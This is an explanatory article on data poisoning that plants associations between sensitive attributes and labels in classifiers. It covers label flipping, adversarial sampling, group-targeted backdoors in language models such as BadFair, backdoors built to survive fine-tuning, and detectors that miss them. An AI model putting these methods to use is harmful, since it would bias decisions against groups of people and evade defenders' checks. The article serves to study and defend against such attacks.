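# Data poisoning that makes classifiers associate sensitive attributes with labels

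## Classifiers, sensitive attributes and poisoned training data

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might sort loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, or chest X-rays into those with and without signs of disease. A training program works out the sorting rule from past cases with known outcomes, so anyone who can alter those cases can alter the rule. Security researchers call this tampering data poisoning.

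Poisoning attacks traditionally aimed to make a classifier wrong more often. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) examines an attacker who instead wants to create or widen a disadvantage for one group of people without much effect on overall accuracy. Such an attacker can make a classifier treat a sensitive attribute as evidence for or against a loan, a job or a diagnosis. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, age or race, on which a decision should not improperly depend.

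### How a classifier gets its rule

Six invented loan records are enough to show the parts.

| Record | Income (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | District | Sex | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 10 | North | M | Repaid |
| 2 | 47 | 8 | North | M | Repaid |
| 3 | 31 | 21 | North | M | Defaulted |
| 4 | 45 | 9 | South | F | Repaid |
| 5 | 28 | 19 | South | F | Defaulted |
| 6 | 33 | 26 | South | F | Defaulted |

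Each row is an example, the columns from income to sex are its features, and the outcome is its label. During training, the program applies a trial rule to the examples, computes a numerical penalty for the errors, called the loss, and adjusts the rule to reduce it. One rule that fits all six rows is to predict repayment whenever income exceeds debt by more than 20,000. On a chart of income against debt, this rule is a straight line, called the decision boundary, that separates predicted repayers from predicted defaulters. Real classifiers often have curved boundaries and far more than two features.

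A classifier can fit its training data well by memorising it, so developers test it on labelled records kept out of training. This held-out test detects memorisation, but it will miss a distortion that the test records share, as can happen when someone tampers with the data before the developer splits it.

In the six rows, two of the three men repaid and only one of the three women did. Sex therefore carries some information about the outcome, and training will use any column that lowers the loss, whether or not a lender should use it. Deleting the sex column does not help much here, because every man lives in North and every woman lives in South, so a model can infer sex from the district. A feature like this is called a proxy. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used the term "redundant encodings" for ways of predicting a protected, or sensitive,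 attribute from other features. They argued that telling an algorithm to ignore the attribute is ineffective because such encodings exist.

With images, there may be no sensitive column to delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists had widely believed the task was almost impossible. The researchers could not find the feature responsible. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. A classifier that looks for disease in an X-ray therefore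 has the patient's race available in its input, even though nobody supplied it. The study does not establish whether a disease classifier uses that information, because its models were trained to predict race rather than disease.

### What an attacker can change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker may need to do nothing else, but one who plants a backdoor must also put a trigger into the inputs when the classifier is in use.

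Attackers differ in how they can alter the data, and the loan table shows that some need only a small change. An attacker who can add invented records might insert several women who defaulted despite high incomes and small debts. One who can only change labels (label flipping) might turn record 4 from "repaid" to "defaulted", which leaves no woman in the table who repaid. Changing a feature works less directly. If the debt in record 5 falls from 19,000 to 2,000, a woman with sound finances appears to have defaulted. Income and debt no longer account for her default, so the classifier can use sex or district instead.

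The attacker can also change the sensitive attribute. Changing record 3 from M to F would give the men a perfect repayment record and the women a rate of one in four. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) studied an adversary who can pick a fixed fraction of the training records and change their protected attributes at will. They were also motivated by cases where people misreport these attributes for strategic reasons or analysts introduce errors when filling in missing values.

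The most restricted attacker can only influence which genuine, correctly labelled records enter the dataset. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, named this adversarial sampling. They reasoned that an attacker may well be unable to forge loan applications, but may belong to an organisation that collects them and so can choose which to include. If the attacker leaves out record 4, every remaining row is true, but none shows a woman repaying. Checking each record for mistakes would find nothing. In the formal version that Chang and colleagues tested, the attacker adds selected genuine records to a clean set and deletes none. They compared this with adversarial labelling, where the attacker may also flip the labels of the added records. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) covers both and adds a third power,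 adversarial feature modification.

Attackers often can't control labels, because experts or automated procedures assign them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses the term "clean-label attack" when the attacker slightly changes the features and leaves a correct label in place.

### Budgets and surrogates

The poisoning budget is the amount of data the attacker may add or alter. Chang and colleagues write it as ε, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With 1,000 clean records and ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 100, which make up 100/1,100, or about 9.1%, of the final training set. Others, including Cinà and colleagues, report poisoned examples as a share of the whole training set, so "10%" can refer to slightly different amounts of poisoned data in different papers. The two measures are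 equal if the attacker alters existing records, because the total then stays the same.

Neither figure shows how concentrated the attack is on one group. Fifty poisoned records are 5% of 1,000, but if only 100 of the 1,000 describe women and the attacker aims all fifty at women, there is one poisoned record about women for every two genuine ones. A percentage can also mislead when datasets are very large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, but that result concerns backdoors in language models and should not be assumed to hold for planted associations in classifiers.

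The damage an attacker can do with a given poisoning budget depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the victim's training data, model type and training settings. Chang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew all of this and also the fairness constraint on the victim's model. Few real attackers would know this much. NIST's main reason for studying the white-box case is to test a system against the worst adversary.

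An attacker with less knowledge can gather similar data, train a surrogate for the victim's model, and design the poisoned records against the surrogate, relying on them to work on the victim's model too. This transfer is more likely to succeed if the two models are similar. Solans and colleagues tested both situations. In their "black-box" setting, the attacker had data from the same distribution as the victim's but did not see the actual training set or the model, and did not query the model. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, and lists access to identically distributed data as a common gray-box assumption. A "black-box" result in a fairness paper may therefore assume that the attacker has a good sample of data from the victim's distribution.

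### Measuring the gap between two groups

Suppose a lender tests a classifier on 200 held-out records of past loans, 100 from each of two groups. "Approved" means the classifier predicted repayment, which is the positive prediction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, approved | 54 | 40 |
| Repaid, refused | 6 | 10 |
| Defaulted, approved | 16 | 5 |
| Defaulted, refused | 24 | 45 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual repayers whom the classifier approves, which is 54/60 = 0.90 in group A and 40/50 = 0.80 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of actual repayers it refuses, 0.10 in group A and 0.20 in group B. In medicine the positive class is usually the disease, so a false negative is a sick patient whom the classifier passes as healthy. The false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom the classifier approves, which is 16/40 = 0.40 in group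 A and 5/50 = 0.10 in group B.

Three measures condense these rates into one number each.

- The statistical parity difference is the gap in the rate of positive predictions, regardless of the true outcome. The classifier approves 70 of 100 in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, so the difference is 0.25.
- The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates: 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.
- The equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and in false positive rate. These are 0.10 and 0.30, so the difference is 0.30.

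The last two come from Hardt and colleagues. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires this only among people with the favourable outcome, here those who repay.

Hardt and colleagues criticized statistical parity, which they call demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other in equal proportions. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier when the groups' true outcome rates differ. In the table, a perfect classifier would approve 60 people in group A and 50 in group B, so its statistical parity difference would be 0.10, and the other two measures would be zero.

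Some papers use a ratio instead. Solans and colleagues divide the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the other group's, which gives 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, for this table. The four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission puts the acceptable minimum at 0.8.

The lender would not have detected any of this from the classifier's accuracy. The classifier is right in 163 of 200 cases (81.5%), and more often for group B (85%) than for group A (78%), even though it refuses creditworthy people in group B at twice the rate of those in group A.

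The abbreviation EOD has different meanings in different papers. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the equal opportunity difference. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) uses it for the equalized odds difference, defined as in Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness. For the same classifier and predictions in the loan table, the equal opportunity difference is 0.10 and the equalized odds difference is 0.30. The equalized odds difference is never the smaller of the two, so if one attack's equalized odds difference is higher than another's equal opportunity difference, the first attack has not necessarily done more damage. Both papers also take absolute values, which removes the sign that would show which group loses.

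### Who could do it, and why

Many people handle training data in their ordinary work. Annotators assign labels. Loan officers make decisions that may later serve as labels, and Chang and colleagues envisaged label flipping through such decisions. Solans and colleagues mention a developer who samples data unfairly for a tool that predicts reoffending, and malicious respondents to an online survey. For hospitals, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) adds staff with routine access to records and vendors of ready-made models, though its attack scenarios are hypothetical.

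Outsiders can poison training data when developers collect it from the internet. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that such datasets can hold billions of examples, too many to check by hand. The paper reported that no real attacks on such datasets were known at the time. Cinà and colleagues list real cases of poisoning, but against systems that take in material from the public. For example, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive statements, and extremists attached an antisemitic label to pictures of portable ovens to corrupt Google's image search. Neither case involved a classifier that makes decisions about people.

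The motives Abtahi and colleagues consider include ideological hostility to a population and personal gain. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might bias credit or loan decisions for profit, or make a government agency's model look unfair to damage the agency's credibility. These aims call for different attacks. Chan and Tong assume an attacker who keeps overall performance steady so that the bias goes undetected unless someone monitors the affected group, which suits someone who wants lasting harm or steady profit. An attacker who wants to discredit an agency needs the unfairness to be noticed, and so has less reason to preserve accuracy.

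## What counts as a planted spurious association

An attacker can bias the six-row loan table against women by inventing records, changing labels or leaving out a true record. The resulting association counts as planted because each of these attacks makes the relationship between sex and repayment in the training data differ from that in the population the lender will serve.

P(repaid | woman) is the share of women in the lender's population who repay, and Q(repaid | woman) is the share in the training data. Someone plants a spurious association by deliberately making Q differ from P while P stays the same. This can be done without any false records. If women's repayment in the population changes after the lender has collected its data, Q will also differ from P, but nobody planted that difference. The definition concerns only the data, so an association can count as planted even if the classifier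 doesn't learn it.

Sometimes the difference appears only among records that are alike in other ways. For example, lowering the debt in record 5 to 2,000 leaves the women's repayment rate at one in three, but among women with small debts the rate falls from one in one to one in two. Chan and Tong's poisoned records strengthen the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label, and weaken the correlation between the other features and the label, so those features are less useful to the classifier.

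Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, calculated how far a simple attack moves Q. The attacker adds records that have the attribute and gives them all label 1. Let p be the poisoned share of the whole training set, t the share of clean records with the attribute, and q the original probability of label 1 for a given kind of record with the attribute. After the attack, that probability becomes

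q′ = (p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Share of clean records with the attribute (t) | q′ if q was 0.1 | q′ if q was 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

A classifier that always predicts the more likely label changes its prediction when the probability crosses 0.5. When the group makes up 5% of the data, the attack reverses predictions even for fairly clear cases. At 30% it reverses them only for borderline cases, and at 70% it doesn't reverse them for either kind of record in the table.

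The attacker in Chase and colleagues' work wants to learn a fact about other people's data, not to harm anyone in the group. Suppose several companies pool records to train a classifier, and one of them wants to know whether 30% or 70% of the others' records describe women. It contributes poisoned records, then checks how the trained classifier labels borderline cases. If cases that had a 40% chance of label 1 before the poisoning now get label 1, the share of women is 30%. With about 10% poison, the attack inferred the property's share correctly more than 90% of the time, both for sex and race in census records and for negative sentiment in company emails. It also worked for a random feature that the researchers had added and that was unrelated to the task.

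The attack by Chase and colleagues counts as planting an association because the attacker deliberately changed how the label depends on the attribute. Whatever the attacker's motive, some women with borderline applications now get a different answer. The researchers judged success by the attacker's guesses about the dataset, so their results do not show how large this side effect was.

### Using the attribute and making more errors

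Papers on these attacks often report a gap between two groups, which can have two causes. The classifier may have learned to use the attribute as evidence, so that changing only the sex in a record can change the prediction. Or it may make more errors on one group without using the attribute. For example, if most women who apply for loans earn around 35,000 and an attacker corrupts the labels of everyone with that income, the classifier will misjudge men at that income just as badly, but it will misjudge more women. Changing only the sex in a record will not change the prediction in this case.

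A classifier can also use the sensitive attribute without producing a gap in error rates between groups. Hardt and colleagues, for example, proposed using the attribute to set different decision thresholds for different groups so that their error rates would be equal. A fairness measure alone therefore can't establish that a classifier has learned a planted association.

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) compares its own method with a subpopulation attack, which changes labels within one chosen group. In one experiment on a classifier of toxic online comments, this attack relabelled comments about Jewish topics as non-toxic. Overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 71.2%, and the accuracy gap between the groups rose from 2.67 to 75.8 percentage points. A gap that large makes it likely that the classifier had come to treat Jewish topics as a sign that a comment was non-toxic. Confirming this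 would require swapping the group named in otherwise identical comments and checking whether the prediction changed.

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, came closer to testing what the classifier had learned. They inserted the sentence "He is a strong actor" into some film reviews and labelled those reviews negative. When they poisoned at least 3% of the training data, many of their classifiers rated every positive test review as negative if it contained the sentence. Accuracy on ordinary reviews usually fell by less than two or three percentage points, even at 10% poison.

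A classifier could get this result by memorising the sentence, so the researchers tried two variations. They first replaced the key word with words the classifier had not met during the attack. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, still failed every time at poisoning rates of 5% or more. The researchers then used a paraphrasing program to rewrite the whole test review. On the shorter of the two review collections, the attack's success rate against BERT and RoBERTa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. These results show that the classifiers had learned something broader than one phrase. It is less clear that they had learned a bias against men, because none of the study's four measures compares the sentence with the same praise for a woman, and a classifier that had learned to label praise for acting as negative would score just as well.

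An earlier attack used mentions of a group as the trigger. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020), Chan, Tay and colleagues used a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and back into text. They averaged the numbers for restaurant reviews that contain the word "Asian", mixed this average into the numbers for other positive reviews, and decoded the results. The same method for female staff turned "Staff is great!" into "Our waitress was so very good!" They then added the rewritten reviews to the training data with a negative label. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with later inputs, because customers will mention waitresses in ordinary reviews.

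### Historical bias, random noise and single targets

Training data often link a group to a label without any attack. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that in one public collection of comments, 57.4% of those containing the word "gay" are toxic, against 9.6% of all comments. A classifier trained on this collection may treat the word as evidence of toxicity, just as it would after an attack. The two cases differ in how the association got there, which matters to an investigator looking for a culprit. It can also matter for repair, since a poisoned dataset may have an earlier clean version, which a historically biased one usually lacks.

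People can also exploit a bias that they did not plant. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, attacked FalconsAI, a deployed filter for sexual images, without changing its training data or internal settings. They searched for small alterations to photographs of faces that made the filter respond differently to different demographic groups, so that its output could be used to crudely detect group membership. This attack falls outside the definition used here because the association was already in the classifier, although they call it a backdoor.

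Random label errors narrow the gap between groups, whereas planting creates or widens one. If each label has the same chance η of being wrong, a group whose true rate is r will have a recorded rate of η + (1 − 2η)r. With η = 0.1, repayment rates of 80% and 60% become 74% and 58%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Noise can create or widen a gap only if it affects one group more than the other. Label flipping alone is therefore not a sign of a planted association. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers generally use label flipping to study a broad loss of accuracy.

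Other attackers target a single case. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an adversary who wants the classifier to give one test case a chosen label, and measures how few training labels the adversary would have to change. Such an attack on the lender might get one named woman refused without changing the decisions on other women's applications. If the attacker relabelled many women with similar records to do this, the attack would also plant an association, whatever its purpose.

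### Backdoors that work on one group

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some training examples and gives them all the same label. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to any input they want classified with that label. Xue and colleagues found that such backdoors barely affect fairness. They think this is because the attacker changes labels without regard to group, so the classifier learns to respond to the trigger the same way for everyone.

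BadFair links the trigger to a group in three steps. The researchers tested these steps on the toxic-comment classifier, with Jewish topics as the target group.

| Poisoned training examples | Triggered target-group comments classified as non-toxic | Other triggered comments classified as non-toxic | Accuracy gap on triggered comments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in all groups, labels changed to non-toxic | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
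| Trigger in the target group only, labels changed | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.50 |
| As above, plus trigger in other comments with correct labels | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 |
| As above, with an optimised trigger | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 |

Restricting the trigger to comments about the target group achieved almost nothing by itself, because every training comment with the trigger was still labelled non-toxic and the classifier could rely on the trigger and ignore the topic. The effect was much larger when the researchers also added the trigger to other comments without changing their labels, which they call anti-poisoning. The trigger then reliably predicted "non-toxic" only in combination with the target group. Anti-poisoning also weakened the attack on the target group, so the researchers used a surrogate model to search for trigger words that would restore its strength.

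Without the trigger, the final classifier looked normal, with accuracy of 88.4%, against 89.3% before the attack, and a gap between groups that rose only from 2.67 to 3.15 points. Across three datasets and three language models, the attack succeeded on 78% to 96% of triggered target-group inputs and produced accuracy gaps of 43 to 79 points. Two programs that detect backdoors by reconstructing their triggers caught only 6 and 9 of 50 BadFair classifiers, though they caught at least 45 of 50 with ordinary backdoors. When the researchers had one of the programs search each group separately, it classified 70% of a sample of 20 classifiers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

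BadFair plants a spurious association only if the trigger counts as a feature. Among comments with the trigger, the training data link the group to the label in a way that doesn't hold in the population, which fits the definition. The classifier treats the groups almost as before when the trigger is absent, so the harm is limited to inputs the attacker can alter. A plain association between sex and default, by contrast, would affect every woman who applied. BadFair still gives better evidence than most attacks that a classifier is using the attribute, because the same trigger worked on 91% of comments about one group and 22% of the rest.

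*Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) extends the idea to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. Users often download such a model and train it further on their own data, which tends to erase backdoors, so this backdoor is designed to survive further training. The attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model, so the attack goes beyond data poisoning. During training, the attacker keeps the model's internal representations of triggered images from the non-target group close to those of the clean images. For the target group, the attacker pushes the two apart and gathers the triggered images into a tight cluster, on the theory that later training will move the cluster as a unit. To prepare for that later training, the attacker also trains the model on substitute tasks and adjusts the trigger after each one.

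In the main test, on photographs of skin lesions, the trigger was meant to make the model classify women's lesions as melanoma. The accuracy gap on triggered images was 49 points at release and 28 to 33 points after two rounds of further training. With an adapted version of BadFair, the gap fell from 56 points to between 6 and 7. On chest X-rays, it fell from 23 points to about 14 or 15 with the new attack, and from 32 to between 2 and 4 with BadFair.

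Some details of the study make its claim of persistence hard to judge. Luo and Shu assume that the attacker has no access to the victim's data, yet they describe poisoning 10% of the training data "at each stage". If the later rounds also contained poison, the backdoor did not have to persist without it. They also report that replaying old data during further training, a common way to stop models forgetting, raised the gap to 71 points. The other training methods in that comparison have gaps of 58 to 69 points, which do not match the 28 to 33 in the main results for the same model and dataset. The model also showed visible bias when released. Without any trigger, its accuracy on skin lesions differed by 8 points between women and men, although this difference later fell below 2.

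### When the attribute really is linked to the disease

Some attributes carry real information about the label. Glaucoma becomes much more common with age, so a classifier trained on unpoisoned data will learn to associate the two. If the association is equally strong among the clinic's patients, Q equals P and nobody has planted anything. An attacker can still exaggerate the association, in which case only the excess over the real one is planted.

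Ageing and glaucoma change the same part of the eye, the optic disc. A classifier whose scores rise with age might therefore be scoring eyes as diseased because they are old, or responding to signs of disease that resemble signs of age. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the first a shortcut and the second an overlap, and devised a test to tell them apart. The models in the study turn each image into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier uses to predict disease.

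The test starts by removing the information about age and sex from the numbers, as far as a linear method can, and retraining the classifier. A drop in AUC could mean either a shortcut or an overlap. Sharma then pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age, and repeats the removal on these pairs. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis in these pairs, so a drop caused by a shortcut should vanish, while one caused by an overlap should remain because the overlap is in the images themselves. Removing any information can lower AUC, so Sharma subtracts the drop that follows the same removal when age and sex are shuffled at random among the patients.

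Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by between 0.008 and 0.09. After matching, no drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 drops. In four of the combinations, matching on age alone left a small drop that looked biological, but it disappeared after matching on sex too. The weakest evidence comes from PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset with 79 usable pairs, too few to match on sex.

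The study also bears on what Gichoya and colleagues left open when they showed that models can identify race from X-rays. The amount of age information a model encoded did not predict how much its disease classifier relied on it. On PAPILA, the model that encoded the least age information had the largest drop. Reliance depended on how age and diagnosis were associated in the classifier's training data, which a poisoning attacker can change.

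Sharma in effect carried out such an attack to check the test. From a larger glaucoma dataset, Sharma kept all the diseased eyes and chose 2,500 healthy ones, either at random or with a preference for younger patients. The preference widened the age difference between diseased and healthy patients from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For one model, the drop from removing age and sex rose from 0.030 to 0.058, while the matched result hardly changed, as it should if the test works. Every image was real and no label had changed, so this was adversarial sampling except for the motive. The test can't show whether an attacker was involved, because a dataset collected in good faith with young controls would produce the same shortcut.

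### Associations planted in generated data

Hospitals and companies sometimes train classifiers on artificial data, partly to protect privacy. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, attacked the programs that generate such data. Their method changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. For two yes-or-no features, the attacker raises the share of examples with both features and the share with neither by ε each, and lowers the share with only the first and the share with only the second by ε each.

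Suppose a dataset of 1,000 patients has 250 in each combination of sex and diagnosis. Poisoning with ε = 0.05 changes these counts to 300 women with the disease, 200 women without it, 200 men with it and 300 men without it. Half the patients are still women and half still have the disease, so checking either total would not reveal the change. But the disease rate has risen from 50% to 60% among women and fallen from 50% to 40% among men.

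The researchers tested the method on photographs of faces and on recipe pictures, training ten generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data for each setting. The correlation between being male and having high cheekbones in the generated faces, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.135 to 0.440 with one type of generator and from −0.063 to 0.161 with another. The frequency of each feature did not change significantly. The attacks required replacing a large share of the training images, 58% in the cheekbone example, although in a separate test with other facial features the effect was significant once the attacker controlled more than about 10%. With the first type of generator, poisoning also significantly worsened a standard measure of image quality, though a victim with no clean generator for comparison might not notice.

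A generator has no label to predict, so it does not yet have an association between an attribute and a label in the sense used here. That association arises when someone trains a classifier on the generator's output and uses one of the linked features as the label. Mohus and colleagues give the example of tying a diagnosis to a gender, but they did not train such a classifier. Their generators also produced weaker correlations than the poisoned data contained, so some of the bias might be lost before it reaches a classifier.

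### Can a planted feature be told from a natural one?

The definition compares the training data with the population, but a developer often has only the training data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can then tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions. Their argument concerns images.

1. A feature is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a grassy background. A backdoor trigger is a feature in the same sense.
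2. An attacker can use a plausible feature as the trigger. The researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat".
3. Features that nobody planted can do the same. A classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet can be made to answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object.
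4. Statistical methods that find poisoned examples as outliers rely on knowing the shape of the clean data. For photographs, nobody has such a description.

Any method for finding backdoors must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack, and the researchers show that existing defences do. Some assume that poisoned examples look different inside the model, others that the trigger is small, that the poison conflicts with accurate prediction on clean data, or that each important natural feature appears in more examples than the attacker can alter. An attack that breaks the assumption can escape the defence. For example, the hats are too large for a method that looks for small triggers.

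The hat and tennis ball examples show that planted and natural features can behave alike, but they don't prove that no test could ever separate them. The argument is stronger for sensitive attributes. If an attacker leaves creditworthy women out of one lender's file, that file may be identical to the file of a lender whose staff rarely approved loans to women and so recorded few who repaid. Any calculation gives the same result on identical files, so nothing in the file could identify the attack.

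The argument rules out only proving tampering from the training data alone. If the data include sex, anyone can still find the association by comparing the repayment rates of men and women. The lender can also decide that sex should not affect its decisions and counteract the association without knowing where it came from. Someone with outside information, such as a trustworthy sample of the population or a record of who supplied which data, can compare Q with P directly.

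Khaddaj and colleagues' own solution is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding a training example with the trigger changes the model's output more than adding one with any other feature. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. The assumption makes sense for an attacker who wants to control individual predictions. But an attacker who wants women to be refused somewhat more often doesn't need sex to outweigh income, so detectors built on this assumption may miss the association.

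## How a classifier learns a planted association

A planted association does harm only if the classifier learns it. Clean records can counteract the poisoned ones, so the outcome depends on what the clean records already show about the attribute. This effect is easy to follow in naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, because it learns by counting.

### A worked example with naive Bayes

For each feature, naive Bayes counts how often each value occurs among records with label 1 and among records with label 0. It classifies a new record by multiplying ratios of these frequencies:

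odds of label 1 = P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0) × P(S = s | Y = 1)/P(S = s | Y = 0) × P(X₁ = x₁ | Y = 1)/P(X₁ = x₁ | Y = 0) × …

Here Y is the label, S is the sensitive attribute, and X₁ and so on are the other features. The classifier predicts label 1 if the product is above 1. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent of each other among records with the same label.

For example, a clean dataset might have 1,000 records, with 250 for each combination of attribute (0 or 1) and label (0 or 1). The first two ratios are both 1, so only the other features affect the prediction. An attacker then adds 50 records with attribute 1 and label 1, and 50 with attribute 0 and label 0.

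| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute 1 | 300 | 250 |
| Attribute 0 | 250 | 300 |

Each label now has 550 records, so the first ratio is still 1. The ratio for attribute 1 has risen to (300/550)/(250/550) = 1.2, and the ratio for attribute 0 has fallen to 250/300, or 0.83. Suppose the attacker copied the other features from genuine records with the same label, so that their ratios stay the same. A person with attribute 1 used to get label 1 if the other features gave that label a probability above 50%. Now 45.5% is enough, while a person with attribute 0 needs 54.5%. Predictions change only for people whose other features give a probability between these two values.

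If the attacker adds k records of each kind, the ratio for attribute 1 is (250 + k)/250.

| Records added of each kind | Poisoning budget (ε) | Ratio for attribute 1 | Probability needed for label 1, attribute 1 | Probability needed for label 1, attribute 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| 250 | 0.5 | 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2,250 | 4.5 | 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

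A ratio of 10 would reverse the label in many fairly clear cases, but it takes 4,500 poisoned records, or 4.5 times the clean data. It takes so many because the clean data contain 250 people with attribute 1 and label 0, and the poison has to outnumber them. As the formula from Chase and colleagues showed, attacking a smaller group takes fewer poisoned records. If only 50 of the clean records had attribute 1, 25 with each label, the original 100 poisoned records would raise the ratio to 75/25 = 3. The effect on people with attribute 0 would be small, since they would need a probability of 52.5% instead of 50%.

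### What unlimited poison can do

Chan and Tong proved that an attacker with an unlimited budget can make naive Bayes predict the sensitive attribute, whatever a record's other features are. The label equals the attribute in every poisoned record. When the classifier predicts the attribute, the statistical parity difference and the equalized odds difference both reach their maximum of 1. For a person with attribute s, the proof compares the score for label s with the score for the other label, one ratio at a time.

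- **Class priors.** The attacker chooses how many records of each kind to add so that the two labels end up equally common. This ratio is exactly 1.
- **Group likelihoods.** The number of records with attribute s and the other label never changes, while the total for each label keeps growing. P(S = s | Y = s) therefore approaches 1, P(S = s | Y = 1 − s) approaches 0, and their ratio grows without limit.
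- **Other features.** The attacker draws each feature's value at random, with every possible value equally likely. As the poison swamps the clean data, each value becomes equally common under both labels, and these ratios approach 1.

The product eventually exceeds 1 for every possible record. The theorem does not give the number of poisoned records this takes, but the worked example allows a rough estimate. Suppose 90% of the clean records with label 1 show a good credit history, compared with 10% of those with label 0, in both groups. A good history then has a ratio of 9 in favour of label 1. If half the poisoned records show a good history, this ratio falls to (450 + k/2)/(50 + k/2). At k = 400, it equals the attribute's ratio of 2.6, so the attacker needs just over 800 poisoned records before a person with attribute 0 and a good history gets label 0. Without the randomised histories,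 the attacker would need 4,000. With ten independent features as strong as this one, all favouring label 1, even the randomised attack needs about 5,500 records.

Assuming an infinite budget also obscures the loss of accuracy. In the worked example, the attribute matches the label in only half the clean records, so a classifier that predicts the label from the attribute alone is right only half the time, and any test on clean data would reveal the loss. When Chan and Tong added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones, the accuracy of naive Bayes fell by about 40 percentage points on all three of their datasets.

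### Learning a rare pattern from a few examples

Poisoning takes fewer records when it uses a pattern that no clean record contains, because there are no clean records with that pattern to outnumber. In naive Bayes, one poisoned record with such a pattern would give a ratio of 1 to 0, which is infinite. Programs usually prevent this by adding 1 to every count. With that change, ten poisoned records with a new pattern would still give a ratio of about 11, which is higher than the ratio that 4,500 poisoned records produced for the balanced attribute.

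Neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal weights to reduce the loss, can be just as sensitive. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, used three datasets of small images, each with ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training examples. They added a pattern to a few training images from one class, the target class, and left the labels correct. Some patterns were small shapes, and others were random speckle across the whole image. They then added the same pattern to test images and measured a "spurious score", the share of test images on which the pattern raised the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1.

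With the strongest speckle, training on three patterned examples instead of none raised the score significantly for every dataset and target class in the main comparison. In some cases one example was enough. The networks generally learned speckle more easily than small shapes. They also learned patterns when the training program randomly shifted the images, and when the pattern resembled the main feature of another class.

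Raising a probability by 0.1 often doesn't change the prediction, so these scores overstate the practical damage. Accuracy on test images with the pattern added began to fall further at around 10 to 100 patterned examples. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

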